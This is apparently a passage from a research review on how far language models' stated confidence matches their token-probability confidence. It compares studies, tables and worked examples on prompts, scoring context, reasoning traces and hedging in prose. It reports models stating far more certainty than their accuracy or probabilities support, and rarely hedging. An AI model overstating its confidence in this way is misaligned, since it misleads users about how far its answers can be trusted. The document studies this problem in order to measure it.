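The scores for "glacier" and "fumes" may be unreliable. Their table gives four pairs of internal and stated confidence: 1.00 and 1.00, 0.99 and 0.20, 0.66 and 1.00, and 0.61 and 0.40. The table for text-davinci-003 has the same four pairs in the same order, beside four different questions. This looks more like a copying error than chance because even the internal scores of 0.66 and 0.61 match exactly, although some overlap is expected when stated confidence can take only six values and many internal scores are close to 1. If it is an error, one set of scores is wrong, and either "glacier" and "fumes" or "garage" and "teach courses" may not belong to the types they illustrate.

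The first of these tables also has a caption that gives CommonsenseQA as the source of its questions, but every CommonsenseQA question has five options. "Fumes" was option H, so that question must come from a dataset with at least eight. QASC fits, since it has eight options per question and covers school science, which would include a question about a spreading gas. A probability of 0.66 is 5.3 times the chance level with eight options, compared with 3.3 times with five.

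### The same answer from different models

Kumar and colleagues also give both scores from four models for three CommonsenseQA questions, listing the same answer for all the models. Each cell shows internal confidence, then stated confidence.

| Question and answer | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a grown lady beetle may spend time doing: "laying clutch" | 0.99, 1.0 | 0.99, 1.0 | 0.99, 1.0 | 0.97, 1.0 |
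| What a ruler measures the length of: "stuff" | 0.99, 0.8 | 0.99, 1.0 | 0.49, 0.6 | 0.43, 0.6 |
| When you can see an electrical circuit in motion: "making toast" | 0.59, 0.2 | 1.00, 1.0 | 0.99, 1.0 | 0.59, 0.6 |

The forced-choice and split-probability readings both attribute a mismatch to the answer options. Every model saw the same options, so the options alone cannot explain why the scores differ so much. The option "stuff", for example, covers anything that a ruler can measure. Any other measurable object among the options would overlap with it, and the split-probability reading would predict that a model divides its probability between them. The scores of Zephyr and Phi-2 are consistent with that, but GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 both gave "stuff" a probability of 0.99. Perhaps the stronger models were better at recognising which option the question's author wanted.

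The same answer can show different patterns in different models. GPT-4 had full confidence in "Making toast" by both measures, while text-davinci-003 gave it a probability of 0.59 and rated it "not certain". The text-davinci-003 result is consistent discordance in the original scheme and internal overconfidence by the signed gap.

### Adding correctness

Each of the four types can occur with a right or a wrong answer, and the eight resulting cases have different consequences for someone who uses the answer.

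| Type | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent alignment | Both signals support a good answer | Neither signal warns of the error |
| Internal overconfidence | The stated confidence casts doubt on a good answer | Only the stated confidence warns of the error |
| External overconfidence | Only the stated confidence supports a good answer | Only the probability warns of the error |
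| Consistent discordance | Both signals cast doubt on a good answer | Both signals warn of the error |

Which cells are harmful depends on the signal the user relies on. Someone reading a chatbot's reply sees only the stated confidence, so the harmful cells are consistent alignment and external overconfidence, where a wrong answer comes with high stated confidence. A program that accepts any answer with a high token probability will let through wrong answers that show consistent alignment or internal overconfidence, even when the model would have rated them "not certain".

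Wrong answers with consistent alignment are dangerous for both kinds of user, and comparing the two signals cannot expose them because the signals agree. External overconfidence about a wrong answer is easier to catch, since the low probability would serve as a warning if the interface displayed it. Low stated confidence in a right answer does less damage, but a reader might waste time checking "school" or discard it for something worse.

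Most of the published examples are harmless. The four cases of consistent alignment all have reasonable answers: finding white mice in a laboratory, washing when dirty, using buses to transport people, and nomads having no home. "Joy", as the emotion that killing people should not cause, is right but scored low on both measures (0.61 and 0.40). "Hear news", as a way to satisfy curiosity (0.69 and 0.40), is reasonable but vague. GPT-4 chose "trees" as the partner of cucumbers in a relationship that benefits both species (0.60 and 0.00). That is probably wrong, since cucumbers depend on pollinators such as bees, and the very low rating was a useful warning. None of the sixteen examples is clearly a wrong answer that the model called "very certain", though "keratin" may be one.

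Such errors occur. Kumar and colleagues report how often text-davinci-003's right and wrong answers came with each of the two highest ratings. The table shows wrong answers as a share of all answers in each dataset, and the last column is the sum of the first two.

| Dataset | "Very certain" and wrong | "Fairly certain" and wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5.1% | 21.9% | 27.0% |
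| QASC | 6.6% | 30.5% | 37.1% |
| RiddleSense | 4.4% | 23.8% | 28.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 2.9% | 17.0% | 19.9% |
| ARC | 4.4% | 14.8% | 19.2% |

The size of the harmful cells therefore depends heavily on whether "fairly certain" counts as high. Kumar and colleagues count it as high in their examples, but in their comparison with correctness they treat it as the appropriate rating for a wrong answer, which is generous to the models. On QASC, text-davinci-003 was wrong on 55% of the answers it called "fairly certain", so a reader who took the phrase to mean an 80% chance of being right would have been badly misled.

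These totals combine the two cells that are harmful to a chatbot's reader. Separating them would require the internal confidence of each wrong answer, but the study compares correctness with stated confidence and with internal confidence in separate analyses. The 37.1% for QASC could therefore be mostly errors that a displayed probability would have exposed, or mostly errors that neither signal could reveal.

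## How common is each pattern?

Researchers have rarely counted how many answers show internal or external overconfidence. They usually report the correlation between internal and external confidence and the average gap between them. The average gap can still show which of the two tends to be higher, and a large gap sets a minimum for the share of answers with that mismatch.

### Thirty open models

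Zhang and colleagues compared the two signals in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, 16 of them base models and 14 instruction-tuned. Most are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Eight of the ten tasks have fixed options, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, spotting paraphrases and answering MMLU questions. Each task has at most 200 questions. The model gave its answer and a rating from 0 to 10 in the same reply.

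Within a single setting (one model on one task with one prompt), the correlation between internal and stated confidence averaged 0.135. At that correlation, one signal accounts for about 2% of the variance in the other.

The correlation looks much stronger, at 0.48, if each setting is first reduced to its average internal and average stated confidence. But this figure mostly reflects a difference between two groups of models. Instruction-tuned models tend to have higher averages on both signals, so putting them on one graph with base models creates an upward trend. Among base models alone the correlation is 0.26, and among instruction-tuned models it is −0.005. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the correlation within settings, which is weak for both groups:

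| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Average internal confidence | 0.57–0.60 | 0.875 |
| Correlation within settings | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Average distance between the signals | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of internal confidence | 0.13–0.14 | 0.286 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The ranges for base models cover two prompts. The difference between the two groups' correlations could be due to chance (p = 0.054), but the difference in the ECE of stated confidence is far too large for that. In the instruction-tuned models, internal confidence was about as badly calibrated as stated confidence, so a small gap between them would not have made either reliable.

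Zhang and colleagues also report that the two signals match better on easier tasks, but the evidence is weak. Across the eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the trend runs from −0.84 to 1.56, so the data are consistent with no effect or a strong effect in either direction. The trend is statistically significant only when Ruin Names is excluded. In that task, models must identify the funniest misspelling of a band or film name, and they did poorly even though their two signals matched unusually well.

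For the two tasks with free-form answers, the researchers used semantic entropy as the internal measure and published correlations for ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models. On TriviaQA, the correlations average 0.40 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.19 for the base models. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, they average 0.08 and −0.03, respectively. The example answers in both prompts had random confidence ratings, which may have taught some models that the ratings were arbitrary.

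### How bunched ratings weaken the correlation

A correlation requires both signals to vary. Suppose a model gives five answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If it rates them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is 1.0. If it rates four answers 9 and one 10, the correlation depends entirely on which answer gets the 10. It is 0.71 if that is the most probable answer, 0 if it is the middle one, and −0.71 if it is the least probable.

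Small base models often behaved like the second case, with most of their ratings around 8 or 10. In large instruction-tuned models, the probabilities also varied little and were often close to 1. A model whose probabilities all lie between 0.97 and 1.00 could reasonably rate every answer 10. Its correlation would be undefined, though its ratings would be about as accurate as a scale of whole numbers allows. A weak correlation in these models therefore sometimes reflects how little their confidence varies, rather than a failure to report the variation.

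Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". Many different probabilities produce the same rating, so readers can't recover the differences from it. Comparisons between model versions fit this description. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the standard deviation of the ratings rose from 1.16 to 1.32 in the 8-billion-parameter base models, and the average correlation for that version change rose from 0.057 to 0.126. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the standard deviation fell from 1.23 to 0.71 in the 14-billion-parameter base models, and the average correlation fell from 0.340 to 0.218.

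When ratings are more varied, the two signals tend to be more strongly correlated but further apart in value. In a regression across 363 settings, an increase of one standard deviation in the spread of the ratings went with increases of 0.19 standard deviations in the correlation and 0.78 in the distance between the signals. A model that uses the whole scale can rank its answers better and still give ratings that are too high or too low. The researchers conclude that the spread and average of the ratings explain more than the model's family or size does. This is doubtful for the correlation, since model size had the same standardised coefficient as the spread, 0.19. The regression also can't show that forcing a model to vary its ratings would help.

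### Praise, insults and irrelevant remarks

If a model's stated confidence were a report of its internal confidence, an irrelevant remark before the question should not affect how well the two match. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using all eight fixed-option tasks. They began some prompts with praise ("You are a genius"), some with insults about the model's grasp of logic, and some with nonsense, such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In another version, they asked the model to make its rating reflect its final-layer probabilities.

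| Added text | Average rating (0–10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Request to match probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and weakened its link to internal confidence. Even insults raised stated confidence, which suggests that the models were reacting to the presence of extra text as much as to its tone. The shifts in rating were small, at most 0.38 points out of 10. Three of the six effects would remain significant after a strict correction for the eight comparisons in the table: the rise in ratings after praise, and the weaker correlations after criticism and irrelevant remarks. Asking the models to match probabilities did not significantly change the ratings or the correlations.

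### The size of the gap on hard questions

Distance and correlation don't show which value is higher, so they can't separate external from internal overconfidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the signed gap in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their internal confidence.

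The table splits each model's overconfidence into the error in its probabilities and the mismatch between the signals. The last column gives a lower bound on the share of answers with a gap above 0.2, the margin used earlier for external overconfidence.

| Model | Stated − internal | Internal − accuracy | Stated − accuracy | Minimum share with external overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.604 | −0.004 | 0.600 | 57% |
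| Mistral-7B | 0.490 | 0.217 | 0.707 | 41% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.466 | 0.142 | 0.608 | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.337 | 0.336 | 0.673 | 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.253 | 0.531 | 0.784 | 7% |

The minimum share of answers above the 0.20 margin follows from the average gap. With ten options, the most probable one has a probability of at least 0.10, so the gap can't exceed 0.90. If a share q of answers is above the margin, the average gap is at most 0.20 + 0.70q, which it reaches when all of those answers have a gap of 0.90 and all the others have a gap of exactly 0.20. Llama's average is 0.604, so q is at least 0.57. The true share is probably much higher, because real gaps are unlikely to fall only at those two values.

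Llama and Gemma both greatly overstated their accuracy, but for different reasons. Llama's internal confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy on average, so nearly all of the error came from its stated confidence. Gemma's internal confidence was already 53 points above its accuracy, and its stated confidence was another 25 points higher.

The same models showed no consistent gap on four easier benchmarks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Their stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than their internal confidence and sometimes worse. Karmakar and Chatterjee left out any combination of model and prompt for which more than a fifth of the replies contained no usable rating. With one prompt, Mistral gave a usable rating for only 0.2% of the film reviews. On MMLU-Pro, all five models still stated more confidence than their probabilities supported, by 24 to 55 points,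 when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

### Hedging in ordinary prose

Most chatbot users never ask for a confidence rating, so they see only the wording of the answer. Yona and colleagues put factual questions to three versions of Google's Gemini and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured internal confidence by how much repeated samples agreed, not by token probability. The models almost never hedged when given an ordinary prompt. Even the most consistent model averaged only about 0.8 agreement on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things.

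An unhedged answer has a decisiveness close to 1, and agreement can't be higher than 1, so under an ordinary prompt the mismatch could only be external overconfidence. The average gap on PopQA was at least about 0.2 for every model.

The reverse pattern appeared once the researchers asked the models to hedge when unsure. The models then hedged on some answers that their samples consistently supported, and still gave other answers decisively when the samples contradicted them. On the faithfulness score, where 0.5 means that the decisiveness of the wording is unrelated to agreement among the samples, the models scored 0.52 to 0.57 with the ordinary prompt and 0.51 to 0.70 when asked to hedge. The highest score, 0.70 for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, fell to 0.53 when the researchers added worked examples to the request.

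These figures leave out questions the models declined to answer. The share of such questions rose from about 1% with the ordinary prompt to 10% with the request to hedge. Some of those refusals may have been the most extreme cases of unnecessary caution, and others may have been justified.

Yona and colleagues' method for scoring hedges may also be unreliable. In a test on 300 hedged answers described in *MetaFaith*, the method's ratings had a Pearson correlation of only 0.21 with people's ratings of the same hedging phrases. A revised method reached 0.67. This hardly affects the finding that models rarely hedge unprompted, since there were almost no hedges to score, but it makes the evidence about misplaced hedges less secure.

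With the revised method, *MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten datasets, again using agreement among sampled answers. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without special instructions, the models' wording matched this agreement poorly, and a general request to express uncertainty helped only slightly.

In an earlier study, Ghafouri and colleagues had GPT-4 judge political statements as true or false and explain each verdict. The assertiveness of the explanations had a correlation of 0.3 with GPT-4's "internal certainty", a score that GPT-4 reported when asked and the researchers then adjusted to fit its accuracy. This low correlation is hard to interpret as evidence of frequent mismatch because both measures are forms of stated confidence, in the terms used here.

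An appendix describes the certainty score as the predicted probability that the political statement is true. If the main comparison uses the same score, a value of 0.03 means GPT-4 was nearly sure the statement was false. A model whose wording perfectly matched its certainty would then be assertive at both ends of the scale and hesitant in the middle, so the correlation between the score and assertiveness could be close to zero.

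Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey in which 467 Americans rated how assertive explanations sounded. Among these explanations, the correlation between certainty and computed assertiveness was only 0.05. But the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation, which would weaken any link between certainty and assertiveness in the originals.

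The published examples include one of each mismatch. An explanation about hospital costs in Florida has a certainty of 0.03 and an assertiveness of 0.68. Another explanation has a certainty of 0.68 and an assertiveness of 0.0. That assertiveness score looks like a mistake, because the text contains hardly any hedges and opens by saying that Donald Trump "did indeed suggest" negotiating down the national debt. The explanation is therefore a poor example of a model sounding less sure than it is.

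### Evidence of underconfidence

The averages from Zhang and colleagues imply that stated confidence falls below internal confidence in some instruction-tuned models. Internal confidence averaged 0.875 and confidence cannot exceed 1, so if stated confidence were never lower than internal confidence, the average distance between them could be at most 0.125. The reported distance is 0.271. This assumes that the distance is an average of absolute differences, which is the natural reading of a distance reported as a single number.

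Under that assumption, stated confidence fell short by at least 0.07 on average over all answers. Many of these shortfalls may be small. If a model rated half of its answers 8 out of 10 when their probability was close to 1, its average shortfall would be about 0.10, but all of those answers would count as agreement with a margin of 0.2. The averages therefore show that the signals differ in both directions, but not that severe cases like "school", with 0.99 and 0.20, are common.

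Base models show no such sign. Zhang and colleagues tested praise and criticism on three models that seem from their names to be base models. Their average stated confidence was 0.84, about 0.25 above the average internal confidence of base models in general. That gap is almost the same as the average distance of 0.241. If the three are typical, nearly all of the mismatch in base models is external overconfidence.

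Other reports of underconfidence compare stated confidence with accuracy. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on science questions from high-school to expert level. They report underconfidence on easy tasks and overconfidence on hard ones, a pattern also found in people. With the usual prompt, which asks for an answer and a confidence score together, any underconfidence was slight. Llama's calibration error was 1.4 percentage points on college biology, where it got 90% of the questions right, and 51 points on expert chemistry, where it got 31% right.

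Llama was clearly underconfident when researchers asked it to look at ten questions and predict how many it could answer. Its accuracy on college biology was again 90%, but its calibration error rose to 17 points. Overconfidence could account for at most 10 of those points, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Models also stated less confidence when asked to respond as a layman, though their accuracy hardly changed. Neither result measures internal overconfidence, because both compare stated confidence with accuracy, not with the probabilities of the answers.

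Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, use "underconfidence" to describe how models respond to objections, rather than a gap between two signals about the same answer. They tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview. The models became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, and resisted changing it. But they also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted the answer than to advice that supported it, and departed from Bayesian updating.

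The result can be reconciled with the finding that criticism raises stated confidence, because the two studies used different kinds of criticism. Zhang and colleagues placed a general insult before a new question, while Kumaran and colleagues gave the model advice about a choice it had just made. Only the advice gave the model a reason to think its answer was wrong.

### Relative frequency and recent models

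External overconfidence is probably the more common pattern in small open models on hard questions, and in chatbot prose when nobody has asked for hedging. For instruction-tuned models on easier questions, the evidence doesn't show which pattern is more common.

The balance may shift as models improve, because neither internal nor stated confidence can exceed 1. When internal confidence is 0.30, stated confidence can be up to 0.70 higher. When internal confidence is 0.97, stated confidence can be at most 0.03 higher but up to 0.97 lower. A stronger model that assigns high probabilities to most of its answers therefore has little room for external overconfidence, and any doubt it expresses will tend to count as internal overconfidence. The gaps of 25 to 60 points on MMLU-Pro come from models that got most of the questions wrong, so they are a poor guide to models that get most of them right.

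None of these studies gives separate figures for the two patterns in the leading commercial models of 2026. The newest models that Zhang and colleagues compared are Qwen3 models with at most 14 billion parameters. The closest evidence for stronger systems is the faithfulness scores of 0.5 to 0.7 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, but these scores don't show whether the models hedge too little or too much. An outside researcher could measure the direction without access to token probabilities by sampling a commercial model's answers repeatedly and checking whether their wording is more or less confident than their consistency warrants.

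## How far does the mismatch depend on how confidence is measured?

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text before it, so researchers have to decide which text to use. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reviews twelve studies that compare stated confidence with a probability-based measure. Some studies measure the probability after a prompt that asks only for an answer, and others after a prompt that also asks for a confidence rating. The studies do not fully specify the prompt for four of their fifteen measures.

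### The same answer after different prompts

Kim and Kang tested how much this choice matters by changing only the scoring context. Five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets in free text, which gave 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model wrote a short guess and a probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess was right. Kim and Kang then computed the geometric mean of the guess's token probabilities in several contexts, keeping the same guess, stated probability and verdict on whether the guess was correct.

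The "bare" context contains only the question and the word "Answer:". The original context is the prompt that asked for the guess and its probability, up to the point where the model began its guess.

| Average over 20 combinations | Bare context | Original context |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| ECE of internal confidence | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.433 |
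| AUROC of internal confidence | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

From the bare context to the original context, internal confidence rose almost fivefold. Its average ECE hardly changed, but only because internal confidence went from below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations to above accuracy in all 20.

The averages also hide large changes within each combination. In the bare context, the absolute difference between the two signals' ECEs averaged 0.304. Changing the context shifted that difference by 0.287, nearly as much as the difference itself. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change reversed which signal was better calibrated, although every answer and every stated probability stayed the same. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was about half as large in base models, but one of those gave usable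 replies to only 12% of the questions.

The AUROC of internal confidence rose in all 20 combinations. Rescaling the probabilities alone would have left it unchanged, so the context changed which answers had higher probabilities.

Most of this change came from asking for a short answer. When Kim and Kang added an instruction to give only a brief guess, without mentioning confidence, average internal confidence rose from 0.185 to 0.562 and its AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Adding the request for a probability to an otherwise complete prompt raised internal confidence from 0.663 to 0.732 but barely changed the AUROC. The short-answer instruction probably matters because chatbots often answer in full sentences without it, so the low probability of a one-word answer reflects the model's usual phrasing as well as its uncertainty.

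Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and states a confidence of 0.5. After the bare question, it gives 0.15 to "Canberra", 0.05 to "Sydney" and 0.80 to words such as "The" that could begin a sentence. An instruction to write only the name rules out the sentences, and the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. With the margin of 0.2 used earlier, the same answer is a case of both kinds of overconfidence:

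| Scoring context | Internal | Stated | Gap | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.15 | 0.50 | +0.35 | External overconfidence |
| Request for a short answer | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 | Internal overconfidence |

The model favours Canberra over Sydney by three to one in both contexts, but the same mechanism can change the ranking of answers to different questions. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer to another question a probability of 0.60 after the request for a short answer. If it begins a sentence only half the time after the bare question, that probability falls to 0.30. The wrong answer then ranks above "Canberra" after the bare question but below it after the request for a short answer.

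Measured confidence also depends on how a model selects its answer. The models in this experiment always chose the most probable next token, so an answer tends to score well in the context that produced it. Kim and Kang had each model answer the questions again after the short-answer instruction. In the bare context, the average scores of the two sets of answers differed by only 0.008. In the original context, the original answers scored 0.187 higher than the new ones. The researchers conclude that no context is neutral. When a score will be used to decide whether a model should give its own answer, they recommend measuring it in the prompt that produced the answer.

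Multiple-choice questions reduce the problem. When the models answered with letters, changing the context shifted the difference in ECE by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. For Qwen3.5-9B, it shifted by 0.148 on MMLU and 0.343 on science questions. Kumar and colleagues used letters and measured the letters' probabilities in the prompt that produced the answer, so their 0.69 for "teeth" is probably less sensitive to context than a free-text score.

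They also divided each option's probability by the total for all the options, which removes the effect of sentence openings. In the invented example, Canberra's share of the two names is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, even after the bare question. This division also caused the large change in ECE in Karmakar and Chatterjee's comparison.

### Combining the tokens of an answer

If an answer has several tokens, the type of mismatch can depend on how a researcher combines the token probabilities. Suppose a model writes a four-digit number with one token per digit, gives those tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.40 and 0.99, and states a confidence of 0.65.

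| Measure of internal confidence | Value | Gap | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.99 | −0.34 | Internal overconfidence |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 | −0.14 | Agreement |
| Lowest token | 0.40 | +0.25 | External overconfidence |
| Product | 0.39 | +0.26 | External overconfidence |

*Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) measures confidence by the lowest token probability, because one wrong digit makes a numerical answer wrong. The paper warns that a mean of the token probabilities can hide a doubtful digit. It says the same of a product, but a product of probabilities can never exceed the lowest of them.

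In Kim and Kang's experiment, where the answers were short, the choice of confidence measure mattered much less than the context. Replacing the geometric mean with the first token's probability changed the difference in ECE by 0.054 in the bare context and 0.060 in the original context. A stricter rule for marking answers correct changed it by 0.181 in the bare context, but that rule cannot affect the gap between internal and stated confidence.

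### Whose answer the model is rating

A model's stated confidence depends on the prompt used to elicit it, including how that prompt presents the answer. A chatbot's input separates the user's messages from the model's replies. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either a user's message or the model's reply, then asked the model how confident it was in that answer.

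The experiment used six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU. The models rated all four options for each question, so three quarters of the rated answers were wrong, and many were ones the model would not have chosen. An answer was the model's "own" only in that the prompt displayed it as the model's reply. The table shows how much higher average confidence was when answers were displayed this way.

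| Measure | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.076 |
| Percentage | 0.181 | 0.112 |
| Seven-step worded scale | 0.268 | 0.222 |

The size of the effect varied widely. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.015 on the percentage scale and 0.025 on the worded scale, while for Qwen3 30B it was 0.354 and 0.461. In further tests on arithmetic problems, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without answer options, the average increase ranged from 0.075 to 0.196.

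The extra confidence also made calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. They note that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have produced the opposite result. The percentage prompts also used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so part of the increase on that scale may come from the wording.

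Kumar and colleagues ask GPT-4 to rate an answer it gave. Their question attributes the answer to "a language model" rather than to the user, but doesn't say that the model is GPT-4. The rating is therefore a self-report only to the extent that GPT-4 bases it on the same information that led it to choose the answer.

A model can favour its own answers even when the prompt does not identify them as its own. Kim and Kang put different answers where the model would normally write its guess and let it write only the probability. On questions it had got wrong, the model gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. Both answers appeared in the same place, so the difference probably comes from the answers themselves. On the trivia questions, the model also gave the dataset's main form of a right answer 0.114 more confidence than an accepted alternative.

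If GPT-4 had rated its answers in the first person, its stated confidence would probably have been higher. As a rough guide, adding the open models' average increase of 0.27 would raise the rating for "school" from 0.20 to 0.47, still 0.52 below its internal confidence of 0.99. But for the answer with an internal confidence of 0.69, the same increase would raise stated confidence from 0.40 to 0.67, nearly closing the gap. The third-person question may therefore have made internal overconfidence look more common and external overconfidence less common.

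### The scale and the timing of the rating

Changing the scale also changes the stated confidence. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests of instruction-tuned models in chat format, the expected calibration error averaged 0.61 for percentages and 0.50 for the worded scale. The error was lower with the worded scale for five of the six models. Some of that advantage may come from the scores the researchers assigned to the words.

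*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 with ratings on a scale of ten labelled levels. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence "100" more than 98% of the time, so its numerical ratings carried almost no information, but its labelled ratings still varied enough to analyse. Across the study's four non-reasoning models, neither scale was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 for the labels and from 0.51 to 0.68 for the numbers.

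The timing of the rating can matter more than the scale. Xu and colleagues ran their ten-question test in two versions. In one, the model answered the questions and estimated its score in the same reply, and in the other it only gave the estimate. On expert chemistry, where the models got 32% to 39% of the questions right, estimating without answering reduced the ECE by about half:

| Model | ECE with answers | ECE without answers |
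|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.472 | 0.222 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.528 | 0.217 |
| GPT-4o | 0.306 | 0.161 |

However, *CALIBER* (2026) explains that a rating given before an answer estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, while a rating given afterward estimates the chance that the particular answer is right. Suppose a model would answer X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time, and that X has a 90% chance of being right and Y a 10% chance. Before answering, the model should state 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. After answering X, it should state 0.9. Both ratings would be accurate, but the researcher compares them with the probability the model gives to a particular answer, and only the second rating is about that answer.

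### Token probabilities after a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning, or trace, before their final answer. By the end, the trace has usually settled on an answer, and the final token only repeats it. Its probability can then be close to 1 even if the model could easily have reached a different answer. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) distinguishes this probability from the probability of the answer given the question alone, which covers every trace that the model might have written:

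P(answer | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning traces lead to answer A and 40% to answer B, and the answer a trace supports always has a final-token probability of 0.99. The probability of A given the question is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. If the model answers A and states a confidence of 0.70, that is 0.29 below the final-token probability, which would count as internal overconfidence, but 0.10 above the probability given the question, which would count as agreement.

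Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested this effect by having seven models answer MMLU questions both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose for all seven models even on questions where the model chose the same option both times, so changes of answer do not explain the result. On those questions, it rose from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

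The probability of an answer can rise after reasoning even when the reasoning contradicts it. One model was asked which of four options was not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrote that bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, was a symptom, and then chose it as the exception. The choice matched the answer key, and its probability was about 10 percentage points higher than without the reasoning. Still, the final probability may carry some information about correctness. In another example, plausible but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong option with a probability of 0.94, while answers after correct reasoning had probabilities above 0.99.

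Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, report the same problem in models that answer questions about images. With reasoning, the models were usually more accurate, but the probabilities of their final answers became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The effect was stronger in a model trained to reason than in one only prompted to. Longer traces tended to go with lower confidence, so trace length does not explain the higher probabilities. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a reliable measure, as the formula would suggest, because each sample follows its own trace.

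Other methods look for doubt within a single trace. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) calculates the probability of every option after each sentence of the reasoning, which shows when the model settles on one. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) averages token confidence over short overlapping stretches and emphasizes the lowest averages. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) leaves out the final answer's tokens because their probabilities can be high even when the reasoning is poor.

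Many words in a trace serve only grammar or style, so their probabilities carry little information about the answer. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) finds that, in the traces it studied, much of what filtering by token confidence detects is trace length. A low confidence score may therefore mainly reflect a long trace.

Reasoning also changes stated confidence. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 270 questions. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, little better than guessing. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80. Average stated confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

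If the final tokens of those wrong answers had probabilities close to 1, as the other studies suggest, the average gap would be about −0.2. By that measure, the model would seem to be moving towards internal overconfidence, even though its stated confidence had become more useful. The final token's probability is therefore a poor way to classify reasoning models' answers.

### The mismatch that remains

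External overconfidence shrinks but does not disappear in the context that gives the highest token probabilities. Kim and Kang report the averages for right and wrong answers in the original context, which allows a direct comparison:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.913 | 0.813 |
| Internal confidence, original context | 0.833 | 0.658 |
| Gap | +0.080 | +0.155 |

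In the bare context, the average gap over all answers was about 0.7, so most of the gap came from the choice of context. The remaining gap was small for right answers and about twice as large for wrong ones. The two signals had different AUROCs, so they still ranked answers differently.

Some of the excess also remains when the model rates an answer from the user. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, only one of the four options can be correct, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. The models' ratings of the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Even the lowest total is too high by an average of about 9 percentage points per option.

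Yona and colleagues measured agreement among samples instead of token probabilities, so the external overconfidence they found in unhedged prose does not depend on a scoring context.

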